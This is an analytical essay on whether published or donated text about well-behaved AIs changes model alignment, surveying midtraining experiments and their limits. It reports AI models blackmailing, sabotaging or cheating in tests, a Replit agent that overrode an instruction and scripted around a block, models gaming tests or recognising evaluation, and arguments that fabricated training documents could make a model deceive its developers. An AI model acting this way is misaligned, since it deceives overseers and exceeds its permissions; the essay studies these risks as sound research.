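Neither audit is much evidence about training, because the chatbots could search the web as they answered, and a page found in a search can affect an answer without having been in the corpus. Only 37 English pages were in Common Crawl a few months earlier, so search is the likelier explanation for most of the citations, although companies also run their own crawlers. Even NewsGuard's one-in-three figure would therefore be weak evidence that planting text in a corpus works.

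The audits are more useful for showing where planted text gets through. The Pravda citations appeared almost entirely in replies to narrow questions on which reputable outlets had published little, gaps that researchers call data voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting these voids deliberately, and Lawfare describes how a phrase repeated across fringe sites can fill one until AI systems reinforce it. These accounts differ from the peer-reviewed study on how much the propagandists achieved, but agree with it that text has the most influence where it has little competition.

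Something similar may hold for writing about AI. So much already exists that one more story about a pleasant robot has a lot of competition. Documents that show an AI facing a serious temptation and behaving well are scarcer. They were rare among the 529 documents that Tice and colleagues labelled, which came mostly from science fiction and AI safety writing. There may also be few accounts of how an AI should design its own successor or weigh the interests of farmed animals. Applying the audits to a model's conduct is a guess, because they tested factual claims and mostly measured search, but a writer loses nothing by choosing a neglected subject.

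### Between averaging and reasoning

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that writing an essay for atheism would influence an AI much. The essay would barely affect an AI that averages over its corpus, and an AI that reasons for itself wouldn't need it. If averaging did decide the AI's views, the few people who follow Silverbook's example and publish thousands of novels would outweigh everyone else. A case for writing therefore needs a "sweet spot" between averaging and reasoning, where one good essay still counts despite millions of careless comments, thousands of journal articles and the AI's own growing ability. Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would produce this but doesn't suggest one.

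The dilemma seems right for an essay on atheism. The share arithmetic supports the half about averaging, and the essay's share would still be tiny if we counted only text about religion, because people have written so much of it. But if only 200 documents discuss a question, one more makes up about half a percent of the total. So an essay can matter to an averaging AI only if few documents cover its subject and the AI treats that subject as distinct from related ones that many documents cover.

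The reasoning half of the dilemma assumes that an essay supplies arguments, but some essays supply observations that an AI can't reach by reasoning, such as what a night nurse saw on a particular ward or what her patients wanted from the machine beside the bed. Alexander accepts that his factual posts are useful to AIs for now, but he expects AIs to review the evidence just as well within a few years. First-hand testimony should stay useful longer than reviews of other people's evidence, but it improves an AI's conduct only if the AI already cares about the people described.

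Text could also influence an AI far cleverer than its writers by shaping the AI's values. Even an AI that reasons well has to start from some aims, and text could shape those aims if they form in training before the AI can reason about them. Later training and the AI's own reflection would then have to leave them largely intact. It would also take enough text to set the aims in the first place, which favours a corpus of billions of tokens over an essay.

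Alexander also considers an AI with just enough built-in values to consult humanity, living and dead, and let them decide the important questions. Writing would then be a kind of vote. If each person counted once, the number of tokens they wrote would hardly matter, and he wonders why anyone would spend a whole writing career on that vote when a short list of moral opinions would do. Such a list might take an hour to write, which would cost $50 at a rate of $50 an hour.

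He also describes a man with good connections at major AI companies who planned to train AIs on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics, from the Torah to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Alexander spent half an hour arguing against the plan. When the man offered to add a book of Alexander's choice, Alexander couldn't think of one. In a collection of 300 books of equal length, each book makes up a third of a percent of the text. A 100,000-word book makes up about four parts in a billion of DeepSeek's corpus, so a place in the collection would multiply its weight by about 800,000. Few writers will be offered a place, and those who want one have to convince the person choosing the books.

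## Estimating what the text does to a model

In experiments, E, the effect of the text on a model, has ranged from no change to a 46-point drop in the misalignment rate. It depends on what the text describes, how the developer trains the model afterwards, and how closely the test resembles the text. The amount of text seems to matter less than any of these.

In every experiment, the researchers put the text into training themselves, in amounts that no essayist could supply. The results therefore show what text does once a developer has accepted it into training. No experiment measured what happens when a crawler picks up an essay from the web.

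### Good examples in a small model's corpus

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. They gave each model 4,174 questions. Each question casts the model as an AI assistant in some situation and offers two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's goals. The harmful action always offers some benefit, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources.

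The team drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources on AI safety. For each question, it generated about 2,800 documents that show an AI behaving well in a similar situation and explain why it rejected the alternative. The documents made up about 1% of the training data, or 5.5 billion tokens across pretraining and midtraining. The misalignment rate on those questions fell from 45% to 9%.

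To check whether the model had simply learned the right answers, the team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. The rate on them still fell from 40% to 6%, which rules out plain memorisation. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk, so even the textbook questions are close to the training documents. A commenter on Tice and colleagues' forum post guessed that much of the effect came from this closeness. A personality test also suggests that the effect was narrow. The documents lowered the models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely changed the five broad traits, such as agreeableness, that psychologists usually measure.

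Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Filtering out most text about AI cut the rate only from 45% to 31%. This is convenient for writers, who can add text to the web but can't remove what others have written.

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, so S, the share of the effect that survives later training, was about 0.7. This estimate is rough because the instruction also lowers the rates.

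The post-training was lighter than a commercial developer's and included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now common at the leading companies. The models were too weak to act as agents, so the test records which action they pick without having them carry it out. Each variant was trained only once.

### Early or late

Trying a donated dataset on an existing model costs a company far less than restarting pretraining, so the dataset's value depends on whether text added late in training works. It worked very well in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Adding 500 million tokens only during midtraining, the last tenth of training, brought the rate down to 6%. Adding the same amount even later, as half of a final billion tokens, brought it down to 0.9%. After post-training, adding the text late no longer had an advantage. The rate was 13.2% for text spread throughout training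 and 15.2% for text added at the very end, without the standing instruction. Adding text late still gave most of the benefit with less than a tenth of the text.

The models reached their final rates fairly early in midtraining, so even 500 million tokens may have been more than necessary. The team tested them after every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, of which about 84 million were synthetic.

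*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that adding such text late in training can greatly reduce its effect. The study used a model to insert a short first-person reflection into each of about 51 million web documents, a tenth of its corpus. In each reflection, the model judges the preceding text by a written constitution of values. The reflections average 53 tokens and total 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training data.

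The main test used moral dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report or hide them. A model with 3 billion parameters that had seen reflections from the start of pretraining chose the risky option 18 points less often than an unmodified model. A model that saw the same reflections only at the end did no better than the unmodified one. Late reflections were enough, however, for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

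The two teams' results may differ because their texts covered different things. The documents by Tice and colleagues describe situations like those in the test, while the reflections comment on ordinary web pages. Text added late in training may be enough to teach a model how an AI behaves in the situations described, but broader values may need longer exposure. This is a guess, since the teams also used different models and post-training. If it is right, a donated dataset should cover the situations its writers care about rather than rely on examples of general good character.

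Early reflections also helped less at a smaller scale. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the training text, they improved the dilemma score by only about 2 points, compared with 18 in the larger model. The larger gain at greater scale is encouraging, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The gain on dilemmas also depended on the developer, because it appeared only when the post-training conversations used the same reflective style. In an earlier, smaller run, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found that changing the marker that introduces the assistant's replies eliminated the protection against jailbreaks. The later team also trained its finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, which weakened the models' values. The models with early reflections kept their lead, and mixing in 3,000 safety examples offset most of the loss. An outside writer can publish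 a comment on a web page but can't copy this method, because only the developer can put the comment inside the training copy of the page, after the assistant's marker.

### Fiction did worse than direct description

Volunteers like to write stories, but stories did badly in the small models. Alongside their scenario documents, Tice and colleagues tested two collections of fiction in midtraining. One contained 5,219 public-domain plots rewritten to include a friendly AI (881 million tokens), and its description and size match the 5,000 novels that Aaron Silverbook released. The other contained 28,872 short stories (346 million tokens) about benevolent beings with an invented name.

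The researchers used an invented name to avoid AI's bad reputation. The name appeared only in stories about kind beings, so a model had no reason to expect bad behavior from them. The researchers therefore told the model that it was one of these beings before asking the questions.

Both collections did far worse than the scenario documents. Models trained on the invented-being stories did better than the unfiltered baseline, but their training data was also filtered, and filtering alone cuts the rate from 45% to 31%. The stories may account for little of the improvement.

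Silverbook calls the result "mildly positive" in *Special Persona Training*, though his stories seemed to do worse than blunt statements that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. This made him more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character. He suggests using the equivalent of *CocoMelon*, a cartoon for toddlers, in the next experiment.

One explanation is that a story spends most of its tokens on plot, scenery and other characters. Tice and colleagues also suspect that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't generalize from a story about a kind companion on the Mississippi to a decision about its own shutdown. The comparison is a little unfair to fiction, however, because only the scenario documents matched the test, and some of those were science fiction passages and film plots. A short story about an AI that accepts a shutdown might do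 much better than a 400-page novel about a pleasant AI.

### Three thousand documents about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh used much less text and measured a value that companies rarely train for. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on about 3,000 documents that present concern for animals as part of good decision-making. They trained another copy on questions paired with compassionate answers, the format that developers use for instruction tuning. A second AI model then graded each copy's answers to 26 open-ended questions, checking, for example, whether an answer suggested a cheap way to reduce harm to animals.

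The copy trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%. This difference of 37 points compares two ways of promoting compassion, so it is not E. The comparison is also uneven, because the first copy was trained on 5.12 million tokens and the second on 0.19 million. Another of their experiments is a better guide to E, because its control model was trained on similar documents about urban density. The model trained on the animal documents scored 56% and the control scored 45%, a gain of 11 points. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, though they never mentioned people.

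Later training removed the advantage over instruction tuning. After 2,500 unrelated examples, the copy trained on documents scored 48% and the instruction-tuned copy 42%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could be chance. The lead had fallen from 36.4 points to half a point, which puts S at about 0.01. The gap narrowed partly because the instruction-tuned copy gained 11 points without any more text about animals, but the copy trained on documents also lost about 25 points.

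Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains why their effect faded while the one found by Tice and colleagues lasted. In this comparison, they added the documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before that stage. A company would probably also add documents before that stage, so the result may underestimate S. But the gain didn't last through even 5,000 examples, which is very few by commercial standards.

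In one of their comparisons, documents claiming that AI assistants naturally care about animals raised the score noticeably more than documents that praised compassion without mentioning AI, which fits the persona account.

### OpenAI's test of an outside dataset

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the documents by Tice and colleagues on a much stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, or 340 million tokens. They trained another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs and gave a third neither set. All three then went through reasoning post-training, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks. They left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

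On the two-option questions from the original study, the copy with good examples did best and the copy with bad examples did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies scored much better.

The ordering did not hold on tests less similar to the documents. In seven chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the untouched copy. The agent tests gave the models chances to break rules secretly or to cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution. The three copies' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The copy trained on good examples did best on the tests about colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking long documents.

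On a chat benchmark about lasting concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the copy trained on documents about good ones. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that both kinds of document make misconduct more noticeable to a model, which then learns good conduct faster during reinforcement learning. Similarly, the model that Tice and colleagues trained on bad examples behaved better than the baseline after post-training. If the researchers' explanation is right, writing honestly about how AIs fail may do as much good as depicting virtuous ones.

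This experiment closely resembles what would happen if the supplied-dataset route succeeded, because an outside group produced a dataset and a company used it in training modelled on its own production process. For a donor, the lack of any gain in the agent tests is therefore more informative than the fall from 45% to 9% in a small model.

### Anthropic's documents and stories

Anthropic reported much better results in May 2026. Its tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Anthropic generated documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it, trained base models on both, then trained those models on ordinary chats so they could hold a conversation.

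Training on 14 million tokens of stories was enough to reduce misbehaviour significantly. A larger set of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the constitutional documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

None of these stories targeted blackmail or the other test situations. Many showed an AI getting through a difficult but ordinary conversation, and narrated how it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm. Similarity between the text and the test therefore can't explain this result, though it might explain the result from Tice and colleagues. Anthropic doesn't know which feature of the stories mattered, and says any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

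The researchers also checked whether the gain survived reinforcement learning. They trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on constitutional documents, then rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The benefit of the documents persisted, which puts S close to 1 under those conditions.

Chats did even better than documents on the same family of tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The average rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on 30 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant itself resisted a temptation like those in the tests lowered the rate only to 15%. Rewriting those responses to include more ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy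 and Nanda, 2026) also reports that training on chats instilled good traits robustly in Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A group that plans to supply a dataset should therefore consider writing advice conversations instead of essays or novels.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested documents and chats together in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on 41 million tokens of generated documents explaining a set of principles for an AI, including how to think about its own replacement, and then on example conversations. Email agents' rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one open model and from 54% to 7% in another. The best conversations alone lowered the rates to 48% and 14%, so adding the documents lowered them by a further 43 and 7 percentage points. In the second model, training on enough conversations with written-out reasoning matched the combination.

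An older experiment at Anthropic found smaller effects. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote 92 million tokens about a Claude that never cheats to get a better score. After training on them, a small Claude model's cheating rate fell from 4.1% to 2.9%, and realistic post-training removed most of the difference. The gain was bound to be small because the rate started at only 4.1%. The blackmail test now has the same limit, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on it and new stories can't lower that rate further.

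### Why the two companies' results differ

OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings partly agree. Both used versions of the same blackmail scenario, and in OpenAI's experiment too, the copy trained on good examples did better in that scenario than the copy trained on bad ones. They disagree about whether the benefit extends to agents' conduct more generally and survives later training.

The quantity of text is a poor explanation. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic saw a clear effect from 14 million.

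The content differed more. OpenAI used fictional scenarios in which some AI chooses an action. Anthropic's documents describe one named character and explain the reasons behind its values, and the tests examined that character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI another name, which suggests that the connection to Claude matters. Explaining the reasons seems to matter too. When Li and colleagues added explanations to a bare list of rules, the share of cases in which one of their models twisted its own safety rules to justify harm fell from 20% to 2%.

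The largest difference is probably in the later training. OpenAI trained its copies to solve problems, without rewarding good conduct. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed in the same direction as the documents.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how much such text can affect a model's behavior. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they gave it 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

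The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the cheapest crew won even though choosing it went against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as strongly as before, so a company that relied on chat tests would have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect as well. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, the documents increased charter-following by 34 points after training on examples but only 8 points after reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned before answering, the gain shrank only slightly. These results come mostly from one simple fictional world, with a single run for most conditions. They still fit the pattern at the two companies, where documents helped when later training agreed with them and helped much less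 when it favored different behavior.

Text also seems to offer little protection when later training rewards cheating. A model that learns to cheat on its tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a failed attempt to prevent this with about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented such cheating as compatible with good character. Tice and colleagues also report that their good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. Anthropic doesn't claim that its documents would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it.

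The tests also differed. Anthropic's main figure comes from a scenario in which the baseline model used blackmail 65% of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI averaged over a wider range of agent tests. Putting Anthropic's documents through OpenAI's training, and testing the result on both companies' scenarios, would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does that, a donor can't know which result to expect from a new dataset.

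### Choosing a number for E

For a supplied dataset, E and S are easiest to estimate together, as the effect that remains after all later training. The best evidence on text from outside groups is the 25 points that Tice and colleagues measured in a small model and the zero that OpenAI found in its agent tests. Anthropic's 46 points came from text the company wrote for its own model and constitution. Someone who expects a one-in-ten chance of a 25-point effect, and no effect otherwise, would enter 2.5 points for E × S. OpenAI's result makes a much higher figure hard to defend. A lower figure is reasonable if the documents are novels or if the company's later training does not cover the subject.

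The effect of a single essay can only be extrapolated from the experiments. Matching the 1% dose in a corpus the size of DeepSeek's would take 82.5 million essays. If the effect grew in proportion to the dose, one essay would have an effect of 36 points divided by 82.5 million, or about 0.0000004 points, before any loss in later training. Twenty years of weekly essays would add up to about 0.0005 points.

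The effect may not be proportional to the dose. The rates in midtraining settled early, which suggests that the first tokens have more effect than later ones, so a small dose could do more than a straight line predicts. But a very small dose could also be too small for a model to learn anything from. Baines and colleagues found that their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, did not respond to any dose they tried, up to 50 million tokens. Even if the straight-line estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, one essay would lower the rate by only 0.0004 points.

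The table lists the experiments in order of dose. The result after the word "against" is the comparison model's. The scores come from different tests, so readers can judge whether an effect was large or small on its own test but can't rank the scores against one another.

| Tokens of added text | Experiment | Measure | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.12 million | Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Compassion score | 77%, against 40% for instruction tuning | 52.2%, against 51.7% |
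| 14 million | Anthropic, stories only | Harmful acts in fictional scenarios | – | Significant fall |
| 41 million | Li and colleagues, first model | Harmful acts by email agents | – | 5%, against 48% for conversations alone |
| 92 million | Hu and colleagues | Cheating rate | 2.9%, against 4.1% | Most of the difference gone |
| 190 million | Baines and colleagues | Choices that follow the charter | – | 90%, or 13% with 2% conflicting examples |
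| 200 million | *Shallow Beliefs* | Misbehaviour spreading from cheating | – | No protection |
| 340 million | OpenAI | Agent tests | – | No significant difference |
| 346 million | Tice and colleagues, invented-being stories | Misalignment rate | Mildly positive | – |
| 500 million | Tice and colleagues, end of training only | Misalignment rate | 0.9%, against 45% | 15.2% |
| 881 million | Tice and colleagues, rewritten novels | Misalignment rate | Far weaker than scenario documents | – |
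| 2.7 billion | *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, from the start | Risky choices in dilemmas | – | 18 points fewer |
| 2.7 billion | *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, at the end | Risky choices in dilemmas | – | No improvement |
| 5.5 billion | Tice and colleagues, throughout training | Misalignment rate | 9%, against 45% | 9%, against 34%, with a standing instruction |
| Large mixed set | Anthropic, constitutional documents and stories | Blackmail rate | – | 19%, against 65% |

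## Discounting for what would happen anyway and for harm

A donor who expects a dataset to produce a gain of 2.5 points (E × S) still has to lower that estimate. The company might have achieved the same gain by itself, a far more capable system might behave the same way regardless of its training text, and the text might do harm.

### Companies can generate their own text

For text aimed at a company like Anthropic, the largest deduction is probably for what the company would write anyway. Anthropic has trained every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 on its own documents, stories and advice conversations. Its researchers can see which failures appear during training, write text to address them, retrain and measure again. They say trying many variants of a dataset was among the most important parts of the work.

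In the last step of preparing their advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Leaving out that step raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%. The constitution is public, so an outside group could copy the step. But it couldn't have run the experiment that showed the step was necessary, because Anthropic doesn't release its base models.

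Replacement also happened quickly. In June 2025, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* named only one person, Alexander Turner, working on training AIs with good examples. Less than a year later, Anthropic was using the method in its products. An estimate of U made in 2025 is therefore out of date, and 0.05 or 0.1 now seems generous enough for Anthropic.

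Turner's advice also favours work inside companies. He wants developers to change how they train AIs. He doesn't ask pessimists about AI to stop sharing their opinions, and he doubts their silence would make a difference among trillions of other tokens. Developers have much stronger tools. They can filter out stories about treacherous machines, give friendly ones more weight, or label both kinds during training and later prompt the model for the friendly kind only. The AI Futures Project agrees that the remedy is to clean the data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing misalignment.

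Turner leaves open the possibility that public discussion of misaligned AI will do harm if the effect turns out to be strong and most developers ignore it. But a single essay, whether friendly or gloomy, has almost no effect, so a writer with something true to say about how AIs fail has little reason to hold it back.

### What outsiders can still add

Companies write about the failures they notice and care about, so they leave some subjects uncovered. An obvious example is the treatment of farmed animals and digital minds, which CaML chose. Even here U isn't 1. The AI Futures Project observes that Claude seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, although people who care less about animals wrote most of the internet. Staff attitudes apparently reach a model through later training, so a dataset on animals probably adds more at a company whose staff don't think about animals.

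Outside text would add most to the models of developers that do nothing of this kind, but these developers are also less likely to accept it. Suppose a company interested in such text has a 30% chance of using a donated dataset, but would have produced nearly all the benefit itself (U = 0.1). An uninterested company has only a 5% chance of using the dataset, but would have done almost nothing otherwise (U = 0.9). P × U is 0.03 for the first company and 0.045 for the second. Donating to the second is therefore worth 50% more, but a donor who looks only at the chance of acceptance will choose the first.

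Publishing the dataset openly helps with both kinds of company, because nobody has to negotiate for it. Tice and colleagues had published theirs, so OpenAI could run its experiment without first writing 230,000 documents.

Outsiders can also produce evidence. Anthropic warns that its methods were developed around its own training systems and constitution, and that other developers may get different results. Independent tests on other models would help those developers decide whether to start their own programmes. Suppose a published experiment makes a company two percentage points more likely to start one, and the programme would lower its model's misalignment rate by ten points. The expected reduction from the experiment is then 0.2 points, the same as from the hypothetical $10,000 set of stories if a company had already agreed to use it. Most of that value comes from the experiment rather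 than the text, so a donor should compare it with other technical research.

### Whether later training settles the matter

The AI Futures Project thinks that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's alignment. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, rather than like the Terminator. Training on hard math and coding problems may matter even more, because it rewards success and can teach an agent to treat everything else as an obstacle. The essay gives the example of an agent on the coding platform Replit that edited a critical file after the user told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block, then tried to talk people into making the edit for it.

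The essay expected such training to grow from 1–10% of computing to half by 2026. The AI Futures Project admits that it knows of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computing to its share of influence over values. The essay predates the main experiments. Anthropic found that the benefit of its documents survived reinforcement learning, which counts against the essay's argument, but OpenAI's agent tests support it.

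The best reply is that early expectations guide a model in situations that later training did not cover. Anthropic considered three explanations for Claude 4's blackmail: the safety training accidentally rewarded it, training on other tasks encouraged it, or the safety training did not cover such situations. Anthropic now favours the third. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so acting as an agent with access to a company's email was unfamiliar. Anthropic's hypothesis is that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. The gains from Anthropic's documents and stories fit this explanation. Further reinforcement learning also improved behaviour, which it probably would not have done if the rewards had caused the blackmail.

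As another case, a reader of the AI Futures essay suggested that chatbots encouraging a user's delusions resemble literary flatterers such as Iago, and may have learned the behavior from them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a simpler explanation is that users reward flattery.

Companies can also close a gap by changing their safety training. When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its safety chats, behaviour in the blackmail scenario and similar tests improved faster, although the model never needed the tools. Each gap a company closes this way leaves less for the text to improve. The text that remains valuable covers situations that developers haven't thought to train on, and Anthropic accepts that it can't list them all.

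Documents may also teach a model about a character without making the model fully adopt it. After training on the constitution, Anthropic's models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

A donor who starts from 2.5 points does not need to deduct for post-training again, because that figure comes from results measured after it. Those results may not carry over to much more capable systems, though. Scott Alexander argues that a superintelligence could reason beyond anything in an essay, which is a reason for a large deduction. The AI Futures Project adds that if a superintelligence's behavior still depends on odd details of its training data, its developers have already failed.

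The deduction could be smaller because developers will probably use systems only slightly more capable than people to check and train later systems. Better behaviour in those earlier systems would be worth a lot even if the text had no direct effect on the later ones. A donor who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the results carry over should reduce 2.5 points to about 0.8.

### The backfire argument

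A forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that generated text could make a very capable model less trustworthy, though its author calls the idea speculative. Models are good at working out where a text came from. Generated stories and articles about good AIs have an artificial style, and no other document in the corpus refers to them, so a capable model could recognise them as fabrications. Earlier experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that models learn to give less weight to unreliable documents.

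The model then adopts a character, which has to fit what the model knows about its own training, including the many invented documents and some conspicuous omissions. One familiar fictional character who fits is the child who discovers that their parents raised them on a false picture of the world, comes to resent the parents, and breaks free. *The Matrix* tells a similar story. The author fears that a model in this role would be inclined to deceive its developers, and that the danger would stay hidden because the method works well on the weaker models that researchers can test.

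One critic replies in the comments that there is no evidence for any of this. The critic also thinks a model without good early examples is more likely to resent its later training than a well-disposed model is to resent, on reflection, what made it that way. That seems right, but both claims are guesses about the psychology of systems that don't exist yet.

The critic also cites *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). *Believe It or Not* trained an open model with 70 billion parameters to believe 24 false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 generated documents (about 20 million tokens) for each. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The model learned the false claims about equally well whether the documents included well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them consistent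 and direct.

This weakens the first step of the backfire argument, but the post's author has two good answers. The experiment used 20 million tokens per claim, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion, more than 500 times as many. Slocum and colleagues also found that beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, broke down more easily when challenged, and that the model represented them differently from real knowledge. The same might be true of what a larger model, with a better understanding of the world, learns from documents about perfect AIs.

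If so, the danger depends on what the documents claim. An invented news report that AIs never misbehave contradicts the published accounts of Claude's blackmail. A story that is plainly fiction makes no claim about the world, so it can't give a model evidence that its makers lied. Anthropic describes its own stories as clearly fictional.

Another commenter argues that a model could resent the documents only if it understood its situation while still in pretraining or remembered them in detail afterwards. By then it would also have trained on many other generated texts, such as material for teaching skills, and would have no obvious reason to single these out. The author answers that text written to teach a skill doesn't interfere with a model's beliefs about the world, whereas these documents do. That distinction is plausible for fake journalism but much less so for fiction.

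### Labelling the text

Both sides agree on one remedy, which is to tell the model that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. The critic doubts that this would weaken the documents' effect. Slocum and colleagues found some indirect support for this doubt when they told models, after training, that the training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. Most of the implanted beliefs weakened only slightly. This evidence is indirect because the models received a warning after training instead of labels on the documents. A direct test would train one model on labelled stories and another on the same stories without labels, then compare their conduct and what they say about their developers.

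In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests that developers tell a model that some of what it learned about subjects such as weapons or security measures was false, without saying which parts. The model would then be uncertain but no longer deceived, and he thinks the developers would keep most of the benefit of the false information.

Finnveden's main reason for honesty is that people may want to make deals with AIs, for example by offering payment for evidence of misalignment. An AI that expects fabrications will doubt a genuine offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns his proposal into a sample company policy, under which the company would not lie to its models inside specially marked passages. The policy relies partly on models learning about the promise from public discussion in their training data.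 Forethought thinks advanced models may be able to tell real internet conversations from synthetic ones. A group that publishes large numbers of invented reports about trustworthy AI companies online could make this harder, while labelled fiction would not.

Records of how people treat AIs also become training data. *The hidden cost of our lies to AI* argues that accounts of what happened to Sydney, an emotional early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, helped teach later models to be guarded about inner experiences. A secret programme of fabricated documents would probably leave similar records once somebody wrote about it.

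Labeling text as AI-generated has almost no downside in a supplied dataset. The downside may be larger on the open web, where filters that remove generated text can use the label to find it. Human-written essays avoid this problem because they need no such label. One commenter on *Alignment pretraining could backfire* is interested in giving extra weight to existing documents of this kind, but suspects, as the post's author does, that there aren't enough of them.

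The author's preferred alternative is an honest statement of principles, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave without giving it a false picture of the world. Anthropic teaches the constitution partly through synthetic documents, however, so the two approaches are less distinct than they look.

### Damage that a test would hide

There is better evidence for a less dramatic risk, that text can improve a model's test score without fixing the underlying fault. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those in that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic concluded that training so close to a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

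Outside groups are likely to make this mistake, because a published test is the easiest thing to write for. OpenAI raises the related possibility that documents on AI conduct might make a model better at recognising when it is being tested, which would improve its score without changing its behaviour elsewhere. A group can reduce the risk by holding back some tests that look nothing like its documents and checking whether scores on those improve too.

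### Mistaken values

Text can also do harm even if it succeeds completely, because its writers were wrong. Someone who wants AIs to protect animals might write stories in which an AI deceives a farmer to save a herd. A model could learn compassion from them, or that deceiving people is fine in a good cause, a lesson it could apply in situations that have nothing to do with animals.

Scott Alexander worries about imposing even values he is confident in. In Astral Codex Ten, he separates the basic framework of a liberal society, such as freedom and fairness, from the ways of life people build on top of it. He argues that an AI would already need the framework in order to care what people want, and that the ways of life are by definition not to be imposed on others. He asks whether he should get a vote if everyone in the year 3000 wants to abolish love, and whether he could forbid his descendants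 to write bad poetry.

Developers and other writers will shape the models anyway, so staying silent doesn't solve this problem. But the problem is a reason to prefer some subjects to others. Stories in which an AI tells the truth, accepts correction and consults the people affected leave later generations free to change their minds. Stories that settle a disputed moral question don't leave that freedom, so a donor should reduce V for them by the chance that the writers have the answer wrong.

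### When the effect could be negative

Most of these deductions only shrink the estimate. Harm can make it negative, and lowering the cost of the work wouldn't change that. This is plausible, because OpenAI's surprising result with documents about bad AIs suggests that researchers can't yet predict the direction of every effect.

Suppose a dataset has a 96% chance of lowering the misalignment rate by 2.5 points and a 4% chance of raising it by 60 points. The expected gain is 0.96 × 2.5 = 2.4 points and the expected loss is 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 points, so the dataset has no expected benefit even though it is very likely to help. Including P and U doesn't change this, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

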